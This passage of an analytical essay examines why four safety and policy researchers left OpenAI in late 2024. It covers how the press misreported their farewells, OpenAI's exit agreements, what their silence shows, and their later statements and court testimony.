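Campbell's case is the clearest. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* admits that Campbell "doesn't directly state any problems" with OpenAI's safety policies. The article still calls it "clear" that these policies fell short of her standards, because she had been close to Brundage and wanted to continue the work elsewhere. That doesn't follow, since a person whose team has just closed may well want to work elsewhere whatever she thinks of the safety policies.

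PC Gamer credited TweakTown for the story and presented it as part of a wave of resignations over culture and safety. In the passages it quoted from Campbell, Brundage and Leike, only Leike complained of too little investment in safety, or anything similar. Readers could easily have thought that Campbell had repeated his accusation.

Futurism made a smaller but more important change, reporting that Campbell decided to leave "because she was troubled by changes at the company". Campbell had written that she was leaving because Brundage and the team were gone, and had mentioned the unsettling changes later, in a different paragraph. She may have connected those changes to her decision, and it would be natural if she did, but Futurism added the "because".

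NDTV reported that Adler had resigned "because he was 'terrified'" of the pace of AI development. Adler had announced that he had left and then said what frightened him. The fear may have been why he left, but he didn't say so.

Brooks's headline had Adler calling AI itself "terrifying" and a "risky gamble". Adler had used those words about the pace of development and the race. The difference matters because someone who fears the race may be quite hopeful about AI that people build slowly. Nolan's headline, which had the labs taking a "very risky gamble" with humanity, was closer to Adler's thread.

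Ngo got better treatment, partly because Transformer quoted so much of his message, but its subheading mentioned only his loss of trust. The article made clear only further down that this was not his only reason. Transformer then grouped Ngo and Weng in its weekly briefing under the line "Safety-focused people keep leaving OpenAI", and added that many of those who had left expressed concerns on the way out. It quoted Ngo's concerns. It had none from Weng to quote, but readers who didn't know her note would probably not have guessed that she left very confident in her team.

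AiNews was slightly inaccurate in reporting that Weng had "mixed emotions" about leaving. In the remarks it quoted, she said she was ready, proud and confident.

The errors about Campbell and Adler all make their departures look more like protests over safety, so a count of protest resignations based on headlines would be too high. The farewells suggest that distrust of OpenAI or disappointment in it played some part in two of the four departures, and neither person complained about a particular safety policy.

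*AI 90 The Wall* gave a more careful argument for being worried. Senior people who already had concerns about AI when they joined OpenAI were deciding, one after another, that they couldn't stay or couldn't make enough progress from inside. This is a good argument because it doesn't depend on any of them having been angry. People who once accepted the compromise, knowing the risks, are better placed than outsiders to notice when it has stopped being worthwhile. This description fits Campbell well and Ngo fairly well. It doesn't fit what Weng wrote, and Adler's thread doesn't show whether it fits him.

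## What the statements left unsaid, and why

Weng wrote about the team she was leaving but not about the company's direction. She ran the Safety Systems team and sat on the Safety and Security Committee from May until it became an independent board committee in September, so she probably knew more than the other three about how OpenAI made safety decisions. But she gave no view on the plan to restructure the company, or on the closing of the AGI Readiness team about two weeks before she resigned. She also didn't name her next employer, which turned out to be Murati's new start-up, but she may not have chosen it by then.

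Ngo had "a lot of unanswered questions" but didn't ask any in public, and Transformer quoted his sentence without suggesting which events he meant. If he wanted to know why the board had fired Altman, he probably doubted the honesty of the people in charge. If he was instead wondering what had become of the computing power promised to the Superalignment team, he had reason to doubt OpenAI's other safety promises too.

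The "shifts" Campbell mentioned could be nearly anything that changed at OpenAI in a year, from how it tested models to how colleagues talked to each other. She also didn't say why she could no longer do her research there. Managers may have turned her projects down, or she may have concluded on her own that none of the remaining teams would want someone to study digital sentience. OpenAI would bear more of the blame in the first case.

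Adler didn't name any OpenAI decision he objected to or explain why he waited about ten weeks to announce that he had left. BGR guessed that he might have witnessed research on AGI at the company, but admitted that this was speculation. It based the guess only on his remark about the AGI race.

Adler was vague about his former employer but specific about other things. He asked people on X for the most important and neglected ideas in AI safety and policy, and said he was excited about "control methods, scheming detection, and safety cases". Control methods limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned, scheming detection means catching a system that secretly works against its overseers, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

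Some of these omissions may be innocent, because Weng, Ngo and Campbell first wrote for colleagues who had lived through the same year and didn't need its events listed. All three then shared their messages with strangers who lacked that background, but people rarely rewrite a farewell for a second audience. This doesn't explain Adler's omissions, since he wrote his thread for the public.

### How the exit agreements worked

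The less innocent explanation starts with the papers OpenAI used to give departing employees. Much of the pay at OpenAI is equity, a stake in the company that employees earn gradually. Equity they have already earned has "vested", and people in Silicon Valley generally assume that nobody can take it back.

Departing employees received termination documents that included a general release, in which they gave up legal claims against OpenAI and promised not to criticise it. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reported that the promise lasted "for the rest of their lives" and that even admitting it existed was a violation.

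OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees with vested equity 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep it. In at least two cases, the documents the company sent expired after seven days. When one of those employees asked for another week to review them, a company representative refused. Another departing employee who asked for more time was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity."

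After one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat. It told him he would keep his equity but could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company lets staff turn equity into cash. Equity isn't worth much to an owner who can't sell it, at least until the company goes public or starts paying out profits.

Departing employees got almost nothing new for signing, since OpenAI was offering them equity they had already earned. Most signed anyway. Kokotajlo refused after he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the money.

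Because departing employees couldn't mention the agreement, outsiders couldn't tell who was content and who had promised to keep quiet, and they didn't know to ask.

### The disclosure and the release

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his criticism of OpenAI's priorities. Altman apologised the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that he said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. He and other executives took questions from staff about the contract on 22 May.

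Altman's claim of ignorance is hard to reconcile with documents he signed. In April 2023 he signed the incorporation documents of the company that holds employees' equity, which gave OpenAI broad power to cancel that equity. He may not have read them closely, but Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the scandal.

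On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it and removing that promise from its standard exit papers. The exception was mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Senior people are the most likely to negotiate these, so the exception could matter more for Weng than for the other three, but there is no evidence that she had such an agreement.

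In practice, the release was less clear-cut than the announcement suggested. Some former employees got an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because the company could later decide to enforce it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, did get a release, but then noticed that he was apparently still barred from revealing that the agreement had existed. He asked for and received the company's permission to talk about it, but wondered whether others were keeping quiet for the same reason.

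Some former OpenAI employees clearly still didn't feel free to speak openly. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking those companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Seven had left OpenAI, and two of those seven signed anonymously, even though the company had begun releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements less than two weeks earlier.

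In July, the dispute moved to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported on a letter of 1 July, written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed. Aaron Nicodemus reported for Compliance Week that they alleged OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting violations of securities law. They also alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and required them to tell the company if they had been in touch with regulators.

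The complaint concerned what employees could tell the government rather than what they could post on X. Even if every allegation was true and OpenAI had fixed every problem, Ngo would have been no freer to publish what he knew about the board crisis.

Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language, and requested copies of any new versions by 15 August. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. When he wrote, OpenAI had been saying for more than two months that it had fixed its exit papers.

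### What still applied in November 2024

If OpenAI stopped requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, as it had announced, the four researchers left without signing one. That would rule out the most notorious explanation for their restraint, though other constraints remained.

Confidentiality was one reason the statements left things out. Agreements to protect a company's secrets are normal in the technology industry, and OpenAI's announcement in May didn't change them. People bound by these agreements can say that AI is dangerous, or that they have lost faith in their employer, but they can't describe an unpublished test result or a private meeting.

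Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, defended this arrangement when he criticised the June letter. He wrote that people who cared about the risks of AGI had "basically been free to care about it in public" and that the one red line was sharing confidential information. If he was right about the rules, a departing researcher who was worried about OpenAI but followed them would have written something much like Adler's thread, which expressed plenty of alarm but didn't describe what happened inside the company. A researcher whose real worry was the race between labs would have written something similar.

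Kokotajlo is a useful comparison because he never signed the promise not to criticise OpenAI. When he and other whistleblowers went public in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations. His only specific complaint in the newspaper article that broke the story was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. He was free to criticise the company and very willing to, but he still offered few details, either because he was held back by confidentiality or because he had little more to tell.

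Equity was another constraint. OpenAI had promised not to cancel it, but the incorporation documents gave the company complete discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. A spokesperson said in May that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change, which stopped short of a promise. According to CNBC, former employees could sell no more than $2 million in at least two earlier tender offers, while the limit for current employees was $10 million. Those limits may have changed by November.

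Even without a threat from OpenAI, you might well hesitate to criticize it if most of your savings were in something you could sell only with its permission. After seven years there, Weng probably had the most to lose of the four, and she was the least critical. But she also had the most say over OpenAI's safety work, so she may have had the least to complain about.

The risk of losing money didn't keep everyone quiet. Leike published his criticism before OpenAI had released anyone from the old agreement. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded the evaluation group METR, had signed that agreement. She wrote in 2024 that, as far as she could recall, financial penalties had never affected what she said, though she had sold all her equity the year before and so had less money at risk than most.

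Barnes thought other things did more to keep researchers from criticising AI companies, including confidentiality and a wish to be seen as neutral experts instead of campaigners. She also described the informal power of the companies, which can lose interest in working with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. This last pressure was probably strong for people from a small group like Brundage's, whose old colleagues were still looking for jobs elsewhere in the company.

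Achiam also argued that if safety researchers get a reputation for denouncing launches afterwards, product teams will stop inviting them to the meetings where they could do some good. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She replied that people brought her into discussions about launches, even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Even if Askell was right about companies in general, a departing researcher who shared Achiam's fear could have kept quiet for the sake of safety.

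Confidentiality best explains why the farewells contain so few details, because it forbids disclosing them. It doesn't explain why anyone would avoid general criticism; loyalty or money would have to explain that. It also doesn't explain Adler's delay, because his thread contains nothing he would have been freer to publish in January than in November.

### How much silence shows

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that someone leaving OpenAI was worried about how the company handled safety. If they then say nothing critical about it, how much should you change your mind?

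How likely it is that a silent leaver was worried depends on how often worried and unworried people keep quiet. In an illustration with invented numbers, worried leavers stay silent 60% of the time and unworried ones 95% of the time, with the other 5% criticising the company for some other reason. Out of 100 leavers of each kind, 60 worried and 95 unworried people would stay silent, so about 39% of the 155 silent people would be worried.

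So a leaver's silence lowers the probability that they were discontented from 50% to 39%. This is only weak evidence that they were content, and if you assumed that every silent leaver was content, you would be wrong about nearly two in five of them.

Criticism is much stronger evidence than silence. In the same example, 40 worried people and 5 unworried ones criticise the company, so 89% of the critics were worried. The table shows how the result changes if worried people are more or less likely to speak up. Its numbers are also invented, and unworried people still stay silent 95% of the time.

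| Worried leavers who stay silent | Chance that a silent leaver was worried | Chance that a critical leaver was worried |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 94% |
| 60% | 39% | 89% |
| 90% | 49% | 67% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

If strong constraints keep almost everyone who is worried quiet, silence is almost no evidence either way. It would be a sign of hidden alarm only if worried people were quieter than contented ones. That could conceivably happen if a company silenced only its critics, but OpenAI's old agreement applied to everyone.

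What a reader believed beforehand also matters a lot. Someone who was 80% sure that a departing researcher was worried would still be about 72% sure after reading a statement that mentioned no concerns. Readers who disagree about what a polite farewell means may have started with different opinions of OpenAI.

Of the four farewells, only Weng's fits the example directly, because she criticised nothing. That doesn't mean there was a 39% chance she was worried. Ngo and Campbell did express concerns, so the question is how much they left out. Adler was plainly worried about AI and was silent only on whether OpenAI was handling it worse than its rivals.

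Private conversations would be better evidence than silence, and a little of that evidence exists from spring 2024. In May, Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the people he had met during two years at the company were "dead serious" about getting AI right. He was a temporary contractor on the Superalignment team with no equity and, as far as he knew, no non-disparagement agreement. When a commenter suggested that the departures pointed to more cynical motives among the leadership, Aaronson replied that he knew most of the people who had left and had talked to many of them since. He said their view of the leadership's motives was probably closer to his own than to the commenter's.

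This counts against the idea that the leavers were all hiding a damning secret about OpenAI's leaders. But Aaronson admitted that he had mostly dealt with people who cared about safety, and he was writing six months before the four left. He was also talking about motives, and someone who thinks OpenAI's leaders mean well can still quit over their bad decisions.

### Ngo's reasons, two months later

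In late January 2025, Ngo filled in part of what his farewell had left out. He did so on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, where people were arguing about how many had left AI companies to protest poor safety policies.

One participant thought only one or two people had criticised OpenAI as they left. Another counted about six who had criticised its reckless attitude to risk, and said that almost everyone who left in the previous year had done so with a big public message, including Ngo, Adler and Brundage. Someone replied that neither Ngo nor Brundage had given safety policies as a reason for leaving.

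The person who had counted six conceded the point about Brundage's statement, but thought Brundage's harsh words about OpenAI since then made the connection clear. They admitted that this was still "tea-leaf reading". The two disagreed about Ngo's message.

Ngo himself then wrote in reply that "OpenAI leadership being untrustworthy" had been a significant factor in his leaving, but that bad safety policies had not. He wished OpenAI would do a few things, above all improve its security. But if that had been why he left, he said, he would have tried harder to find out what security measures the company already had and raised specific objections internally first.

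He was also unsure what good safety policies would look like. He called many of the policies that safety researchers had pushed for, including some of his own, "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for keeping up a pretence. He meant that they were useful for showing that a company was willing to make sacrifices for safety, but did little to make anything safer.

Part of the disagreement was over what counts as safety policy. Distrust of the leadership and unhappiness with safety policy overlap a good deal if the term covers not making employees sign non-disparagement agreements, but they are different complaints if that is a matter of how a company governs itself. The participant who had used the broader sense accepted that this might have caused the confusion.

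In November, Ngo wrote only that events had made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world. He later called the company's leaders "untrustworthy," which is much harsher. So his farewell softened his view of OpenAI, even though he had asked people to take it literally. He didn't include a complaint about safety policy because that wasn't why he left.

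## What the four have said and done since

Ngo was the first of the four to speak more harshly about OpenAI than he had in his farewell. By April 2025, Adler and Campbell had joined him in a court filing against the company's planned restructuring, and in May 2026 Campbell testified about OpenAI under oath. Weng, who did not join the filing, co-founded a rival company and returned to OpenAI in July 2026.

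### The brief by twelve former employees

Musk was suing OpenAI, Altman and others, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit mission he helped set in 2015. On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for permission to submit an amicus brief, which lets people who aren't parties to a case give the court their views. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists Adler, Campbell and Ngo among the twelve, but not Weng.

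The twelve argued that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. Former employees are well placed to make this argument because they know what OpenAI told recruits. If the mission was part of the offer, then dropping it would let down staff who could have worked elsewhere, regardless of what OpenAI owed Musk.

Todor Markov, who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic, made the harshest criticisms in the filing, in a three-page declaration of his own. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. He also called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without restraining the company. Adler, Campbell and Ngo put their names to the filing that included this declaration, so they presumably didn't find it outrageous, but it states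 Markov's views and not necessarily theirs.

OpenAI did not respond directly to what Markov said about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was only turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. It added that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", had the same structure. The comparison is a fair point against anyone who thinks no AI company should have this structure, but a weaker reply to people who say OpenAI promised them something different.

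Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Any of the others who still held equity were also arguing against their own financial interest, which makes the brief more credible.

But the brief is better evidence of what the three thought in April 2025 than of why they left. News of the restructuring broke in September 2024, so they very likely knew about it when they resigned, yet none of them mentioned it in a farewell. They may have kept their objections to themselves, or they may have come to object to the plan more once OpenAI announced it publicly, as Markov said he did.

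Eight of the twelve had left during 2024, from Saunders in February to Campbell at the end of November. People who left at both ends of the year signed the same legal brief, which makes it a bit harder to argue that the autumn group had worries of its own. The brief is weak evidence on this point, though, since people with different grievances can agree on one argument for a judge.

We can infer very little from Weng's absence. The lawyers may never have asked her, and she had just helped start a company that competes with OpenAI, which is a good reason to stay out of someone else's lawsuit against it.

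### Campbell's testimony

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness in Oakland on 7 May 2026. They chose their questions to persuade the jury that OpenAI had strayed from its mission. But she was under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge her, so her testimony deserves more weight than a podcast interview or a post on X.

She said OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and people commonly talked about AGI and safety, but over time it became "more like a product-focused organization", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She also told the court she had worried about the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced, The Mendocino Voice reported.

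In her farewell, Campbell did not specify which "shifts" had unsettled her. The change of directors is now the most likely candidate, since it falls within the year or so that she wrote about. The move towards products fits less well, because she described it as happening throughout her time at the company.

Her account of why she left closely matches her farewell. Members of the AGI Readiness team could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she didn't see one that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She told the court that OpenAI would have trouble achieving its mission without such work, according to The Mendocino Voice. So OpenAI hadn't pushed her out, and she seems to have concluded that her research had no future there. She testified that about half of her team left OpenAI instead of taking another job there, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*,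 though the team was small, so that may be only a handful of people.

Her next job supports her explanation. She became managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. This is close to her work on digital sentience at OpenAI.

Business Insider wrote in a heading above her testimony that she quit "over safety". This simplifies what she said, but it is more accurate than similar headlines were in 2024. The research she couldn't continue was about preparing for AGI, and by 2026 she had testified under oath that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that research.

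The Mendocino Voice made a more serious mistake when it reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both the AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams. OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment in May, more than five months before it closed AGI Readiness. Either Campbell misspoke or the reporter combined two parts of her testimony. The wrong date falsely suggests that OpenAI shut both of its long-term safety teams at once, just as people were leaving, and that this was a common cause of the autumn exits.

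### GPT-4 in India

Campbell's most specific complaint was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviews models, had evaluated it. She told the court that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to have safety processes that people could rely on it to follow.

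People who skip a review because the risk looks low are relying on their own guess about the risk the review is meant to check. The habit is also hard to drop later, when the models are more capable and the pressure to launch is greater. Both problems remain even if treating every small release like a dangerous one wastes effort and nobody was hurt by skipping this review.

The release Campbell described in her testimony appears to be the Bing release that Kokotajlo complained about in June 2024. Her account supports his, although it's unclear whether she knew about the release first-hand. TechCrunch reported that the release was one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman in 2023, so it happened at least a year before she left.

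Campbell's complaint, as TechCrunch reported it, was about Microsoft's release and the missing review, and did not include an accusation that Altman had lied. A separate dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that he had wrongly claimed OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the safety board to review Turbo. Business Insider placed the Turbo launch in India as well, but it may have confused the two launches.

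### The cross-examination and the verdict

When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, Campbell accepted that building AGI probably required a lot of funding, but added that creating a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. The Mendocino Voice reported that she also agreed that commercial AI products needed computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

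The two answers are consistent if OpenAI's mission is broader than building AGI, as she had reminded her colleagues in her farewell. Research on how to govern AGI doesn't need a giant data centre. OpenAI could reply that it needs the money and computing power even for the second half of its mission, because a company without leading models would have little influence over how AGI turns out. This disagreement is more basic than the one about Bing, and cross-examination could not have settled it.

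The lawyers also got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded. This was embarrassing for Musk because his own witness had rated his company below the one he was suing. The comparison is less relevant to whether OpenAI kept its promises, since a company can fall short of its own standards and still be more careful than a competitor.

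Campbell also had to explain why she had signed the November 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return. She said she had feared that without him OpenAI would fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her reason is believable, and it suggests that some of the staff were less confident in Altman than the letter made them look. But she gave it two and a half years later, as a witness for his opponent, and people's memories of their motives tend to shift towards their current views.

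On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI won the case because of a deadline, so the court didn't decide whether the company had neglected safety or whether Campbell was right. The jury had also heard the opposite view from Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He testified that it had "not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety". Kolter and Campbell could both have been describing their experience honestly, since they overlapped at the company for only about three months, and a director and a policy researcher see different parts of it.

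### Ngo on Altman and the AI companies

In an interview apparently recorded in early 2026, Ngo told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that he had been OpenAI's in-house futurist, a role that existed because Altman wanted it. Altman had first contacted him on Facebook, and the two met "pretty regularly" while Ngo worked there. He had a lot of intellectual freedom and little pressure to do any particular kind of research. Achiam, who had defended OpenAI's confidentiality rules in 2024, now has the job.

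These meetings make the "unanswered questions" in Ngo's farewell more striking, because he had regular access to the person best placed to answer them. Perhaps he didn't feel able to ask, or he asked and didn't believe the answers. Some answers came out at the trial, where McCauley said the board had come to doubt that it could trust what Altman told it, but Ngo may have had different questions.

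Ngo told Hsu that Altman has "a very earnest mode" and "a Machiavellian mode". Ngo thought Altman was so good at both that people who had seen the first were often shocked by the second. He also thought it would be hard to explain what happened at OpenAI without knowing how earnest Altman can be.

This is milder than calling OpenAI's leadership "untrustworthy", as he had in January 2025, though the two descriptions are compatible, since you can't fully trust someone if you don't know which mode he is in. The setting may have influenced the tone. Altman had been an early investor in one of Hsu's companies, and Hsu had just defended him as a fairly straight talker.

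Ngo said that he was not alluding to anything secret, and that anyone could see the two modes in OpenAI's public dramas. His description is therefore weaker inside evidence than his meetings with Altman might suggest. He knew Altman, but he asked people to check his judgement against events they already knew about.

Hsu argued that anyone who runs a large organisation has to be Machiavellian at times, even with wholly altruistic goals. Ngo thought that was "somewhat true" and said he had struggled with what standards to apply to the heads of AI companies. OpenAI staff had argued about this during the scandal over the non-disparagement agreements. Some said such agreements were fairly normal for a hedge fund, and others replied that OpenAI wasn't trying to be one.

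Ngo himself argued that the standard should rise with the power someone is trying to gain. If the head of an AI company believes he is building something that will change the world, it's reasonable to compare him with a wartime general or a political leader instead of an average chief executive. Ngo expected fewer and fewer people to dismiss claims about changing the world as sales talk. The argument holds whether or not they are, because a leader who asks for money and trust by saying AGI is coming can hardly ask for ordinary business standards by denying it.

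Ngo was also more concrete about why it is hard to do good from inside an AI company. In his account, each new AGI company took AGI more seriously than the one before and claimed to care more about safety. The claim was often true by measurable standards. OpenAI put more effort per person into safety than Google DeepMind, and Anthropic more than OpenAI. But taking AGI seriously also made each company better at advancing towards AGI, which Ngo called "a rough trap".

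This probably explains what Ngo meant in 2024 when he wrote that it was hard to contribute "in a robustly positive way". A safety researcher who joins the most safety-minded company may be strengthening the company that will speed up the race the most. On this view, OpenAI could have doubled its safety budget without removing his doubt. He also suggested in passing that Musk would probably have done better to do nothing than to found OpenAI, as an example of how hard entrepreneurs find it not to act.

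Ngo also had doubts about some of the safety research that OpenAI had funded. He singled out weak-to-strong generalization, which studies whether a less capable supervisor can get good behaviour out of a more capable model. He said it was hard to see how this work could have led to much progress even if it had achieved its goal. That fits his earlier remark that many proposed safety policies were mostly for show. Ngo distrusted OpenAI's leaders but did not share Leike's main complaint, that good safety work had to fight for resources.

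When asked which company head he would pick to win the race, Ngo leaned towards Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, where Ngo had once worked. He called Hassabis the most "normal" and less single-minded than the others, which he thought was a good quality in someone playing power games. The endorsement was lukewarm, and Ngo had not worked with Hassabis much.

Ngo has kept to the plan in his farewell. He does theoretical research on his own and hopes to do so "indefinitely", because he thinks even subtle institutional pressure changes what people are willing to think about. He models an intelligent mind as a group of smaller agents with different goals, which can cooperate or conflict. In December 2025 he published *The Gentle Romance*, a collection of stories about AI. His work since leaving makes it easier to believe that a wish for independence was one of his real reasons for going.

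### Adler on OpenAI's products

Adler said much more about OpenAI in his 2025 podcast interview than in his farewell thread. In October 2025 he criticised the company by name in an essay for The New York Times, just after Altman announced that OpenAI had reduced serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT and would soon let verified adults use it for erotica.

Adler wrote that people deserved more than OpenAI's word for this and that the company should publish evidence. He gave the kind of first-hand detail his thread had lacked. In 2021, when he was leading product safety, OpenAI found that users of a text-based adventure game built on its models were producing a lot of sexual content, some of it violent.

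Adler's essay was about harm to people who use chatbots today, while his thread was about whether humanity would survive a race to AGI. Both reflect his view that companies under competitive pressure will cut corners, so outsiders need a way to check what they say. The essay shows that he had become more critical of OpenAI by late 2025, but the mental health problems and Altman's announcement came after he left, so they can't explain why he resigned in November 2024.

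### Weng at Thinking Machines Lab and back at OpenAI

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with Weng and four others, as Ramesh recounted in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (2026). Two of the others, Schulman and Zoph, had also left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2024. The company raised $2 billion and built its own AI models.

Weng's decision to help build another frontier AI company is probably the most informative thing she did after her farewell. Ngo chose independent research and Campbell a small nonprofit. Someone who had left OpenAI because she thought such companies were too dangerous would be unlikely to start one three months later. Weng could still have thought that OpenAI was developing AI badly and that Murati would do it better. An earlier group had left to found Anthropic for roughly the same kind of reason.

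Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines at the end of July 2026. In a letter to colleagues that she made public, she wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. She said the "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what [her] health can sustain physically" (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). She had tried to take sick leave while the company was rushing to release Inkling, its first open-weight model, but felt guilty about stopping while everyone else kept working.

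OpenAI confirmed her return on 29 July, within about two days of her letter. She was to lead a team supporting the company's internal research, including work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Some people found the quick return odd because she had just said she was worn out. Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report, pointed out that her letter had not said she wanted to leave AI. She had asked for a job with a clearer scope and a more predictable environment, where she was not a co-founder.

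Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) was less sympathetic, using Weng as an example of AI founders who abandon their investors sooner than earlier generations did. Money may also have been a factor. Axios reported that some researchers wanted equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies went public, though it did not say this about Weng. Her own explanation is detailed and rather unflattering about life as a founder, and there is no good reason to disbelieve it.

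Huxiu also discussed her first departure, writing in the body of the article that the public evidence isn't enough to attribute her 2024 exit to disappointment with OpenAI or a clash over safety. In the summary, however, it states flatly that she had no such disagreement either time she left. Her new job makes a serious disagreement even less likely than her return alone would, since many safety researchers regard recursive self-improvement as one of the most dangerous things an AI company could pursue, and someone who distrusted OpenAI would want to be very sure of the company before helping it do so.

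But she may think this work especially needs someone who knows about safety. She had also written publicly about how AI systems might improve themselves just weeks before she changed jobs, so the subject itself may have attracted her.

By the time Weng left Thinking Machines, four of its six founders had gone in about a year and a half, and Huxiu cited a Business Insider count that 13 of the 42 founding staff had left. Reports on those exits cite pressure, health and rival offers, and hardly mention safety. AI companies can evidently lose senior people very fast for ordinary reasons, so a cluster of exits from OpenAI isn't in itself a sign that something was wrong with its approach to safety.

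### What they already knew in 2024

A later criticism can help explain a resignation only if the person already knew about the issue when they resigned. It helps much more if they also say the issue influenced their decision. The table applies this test to the main later statements and actions.

| Later statement or action | When the underlying events happened | What it shows about the 2024 exit |
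|---|---|---|
| Ngo: OpenAI's leadership was untrustworthy | Before he left | He called it a significant factor |
| Ngo: each more safety-minded company also speeds up the race | Mostly before he left | Probably the doubt behind a line in his farewell |
| Campbell: no job for the research she wanted to do | Autumn 2024 | Her stated reason, then and under oath |
| Campbell: new directors had less safety experience | After November 2023 | She worried about it, and it fits the "shifts" in her farewell |
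| Campbell: GPT-4 in India | Before November 2023 | Unclear, since she didn't tie it to her decision |
| Adler, Campbell and Ngo: the brief on restructuring | Plan reported in September 2024 and announced later | They very likely knew of the plan but didn't mention it on leaving |
| Adler: OpenAI should prove that its fixes work | 2025 | Nothing direct |
| Weng: return to OpenAI | July 2026 | Makes a serious quarrel in 2024 less likely |

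Ngo and Campbell passed most of this test. Their later criticisms were largely about things they had seen before they left, and matched hints in their farewells. Both had evidently held something back in November 2024. Ngo's distrust of the leadership was a much bigger omission than Campbell's worry about new directors.

Adler's case is different because, although he became much more critical of OpenAI in public, the criticism in his essay was mainly a response to what the company did in 2025. He could have been holding back too when he left, and four years at the company would have given him things to criticize. But his thread didn't give a reason for leaving, and neither does the brief or the essay, so it would be a mistake to treat his opinions of late 2025 as his reasons for resigning a year earlier.

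## Whether the exits had a common cause

Four people may leave a company within about three weeks because the same thing drove them all out, because one exit prompted the next, or by chance. It's hard to tell from outside which happened. If OpenAI closed a team and two of its members then left, both may have left because they had lost their work, or one may have left only because the other did.

Weng, Ngo and Adler all left in the same week in mid-November, which could be a coincidence. At least 22 people who worked on safety or governance left OpenAI during 2024. If each of them had picked a week of the year at random, the chance of at least one week with three or more exits would be a bit more than one in three. The dates alone are therefore weak evidence of a common cause, and stronger evidence would have to come from what people said and where they worked.

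### Brundage's resignation

Miles Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October 2024, and his last day was two days later. He had been at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a policy researcher, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness, advising the executives and the board. His teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and had led the work on its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested it.

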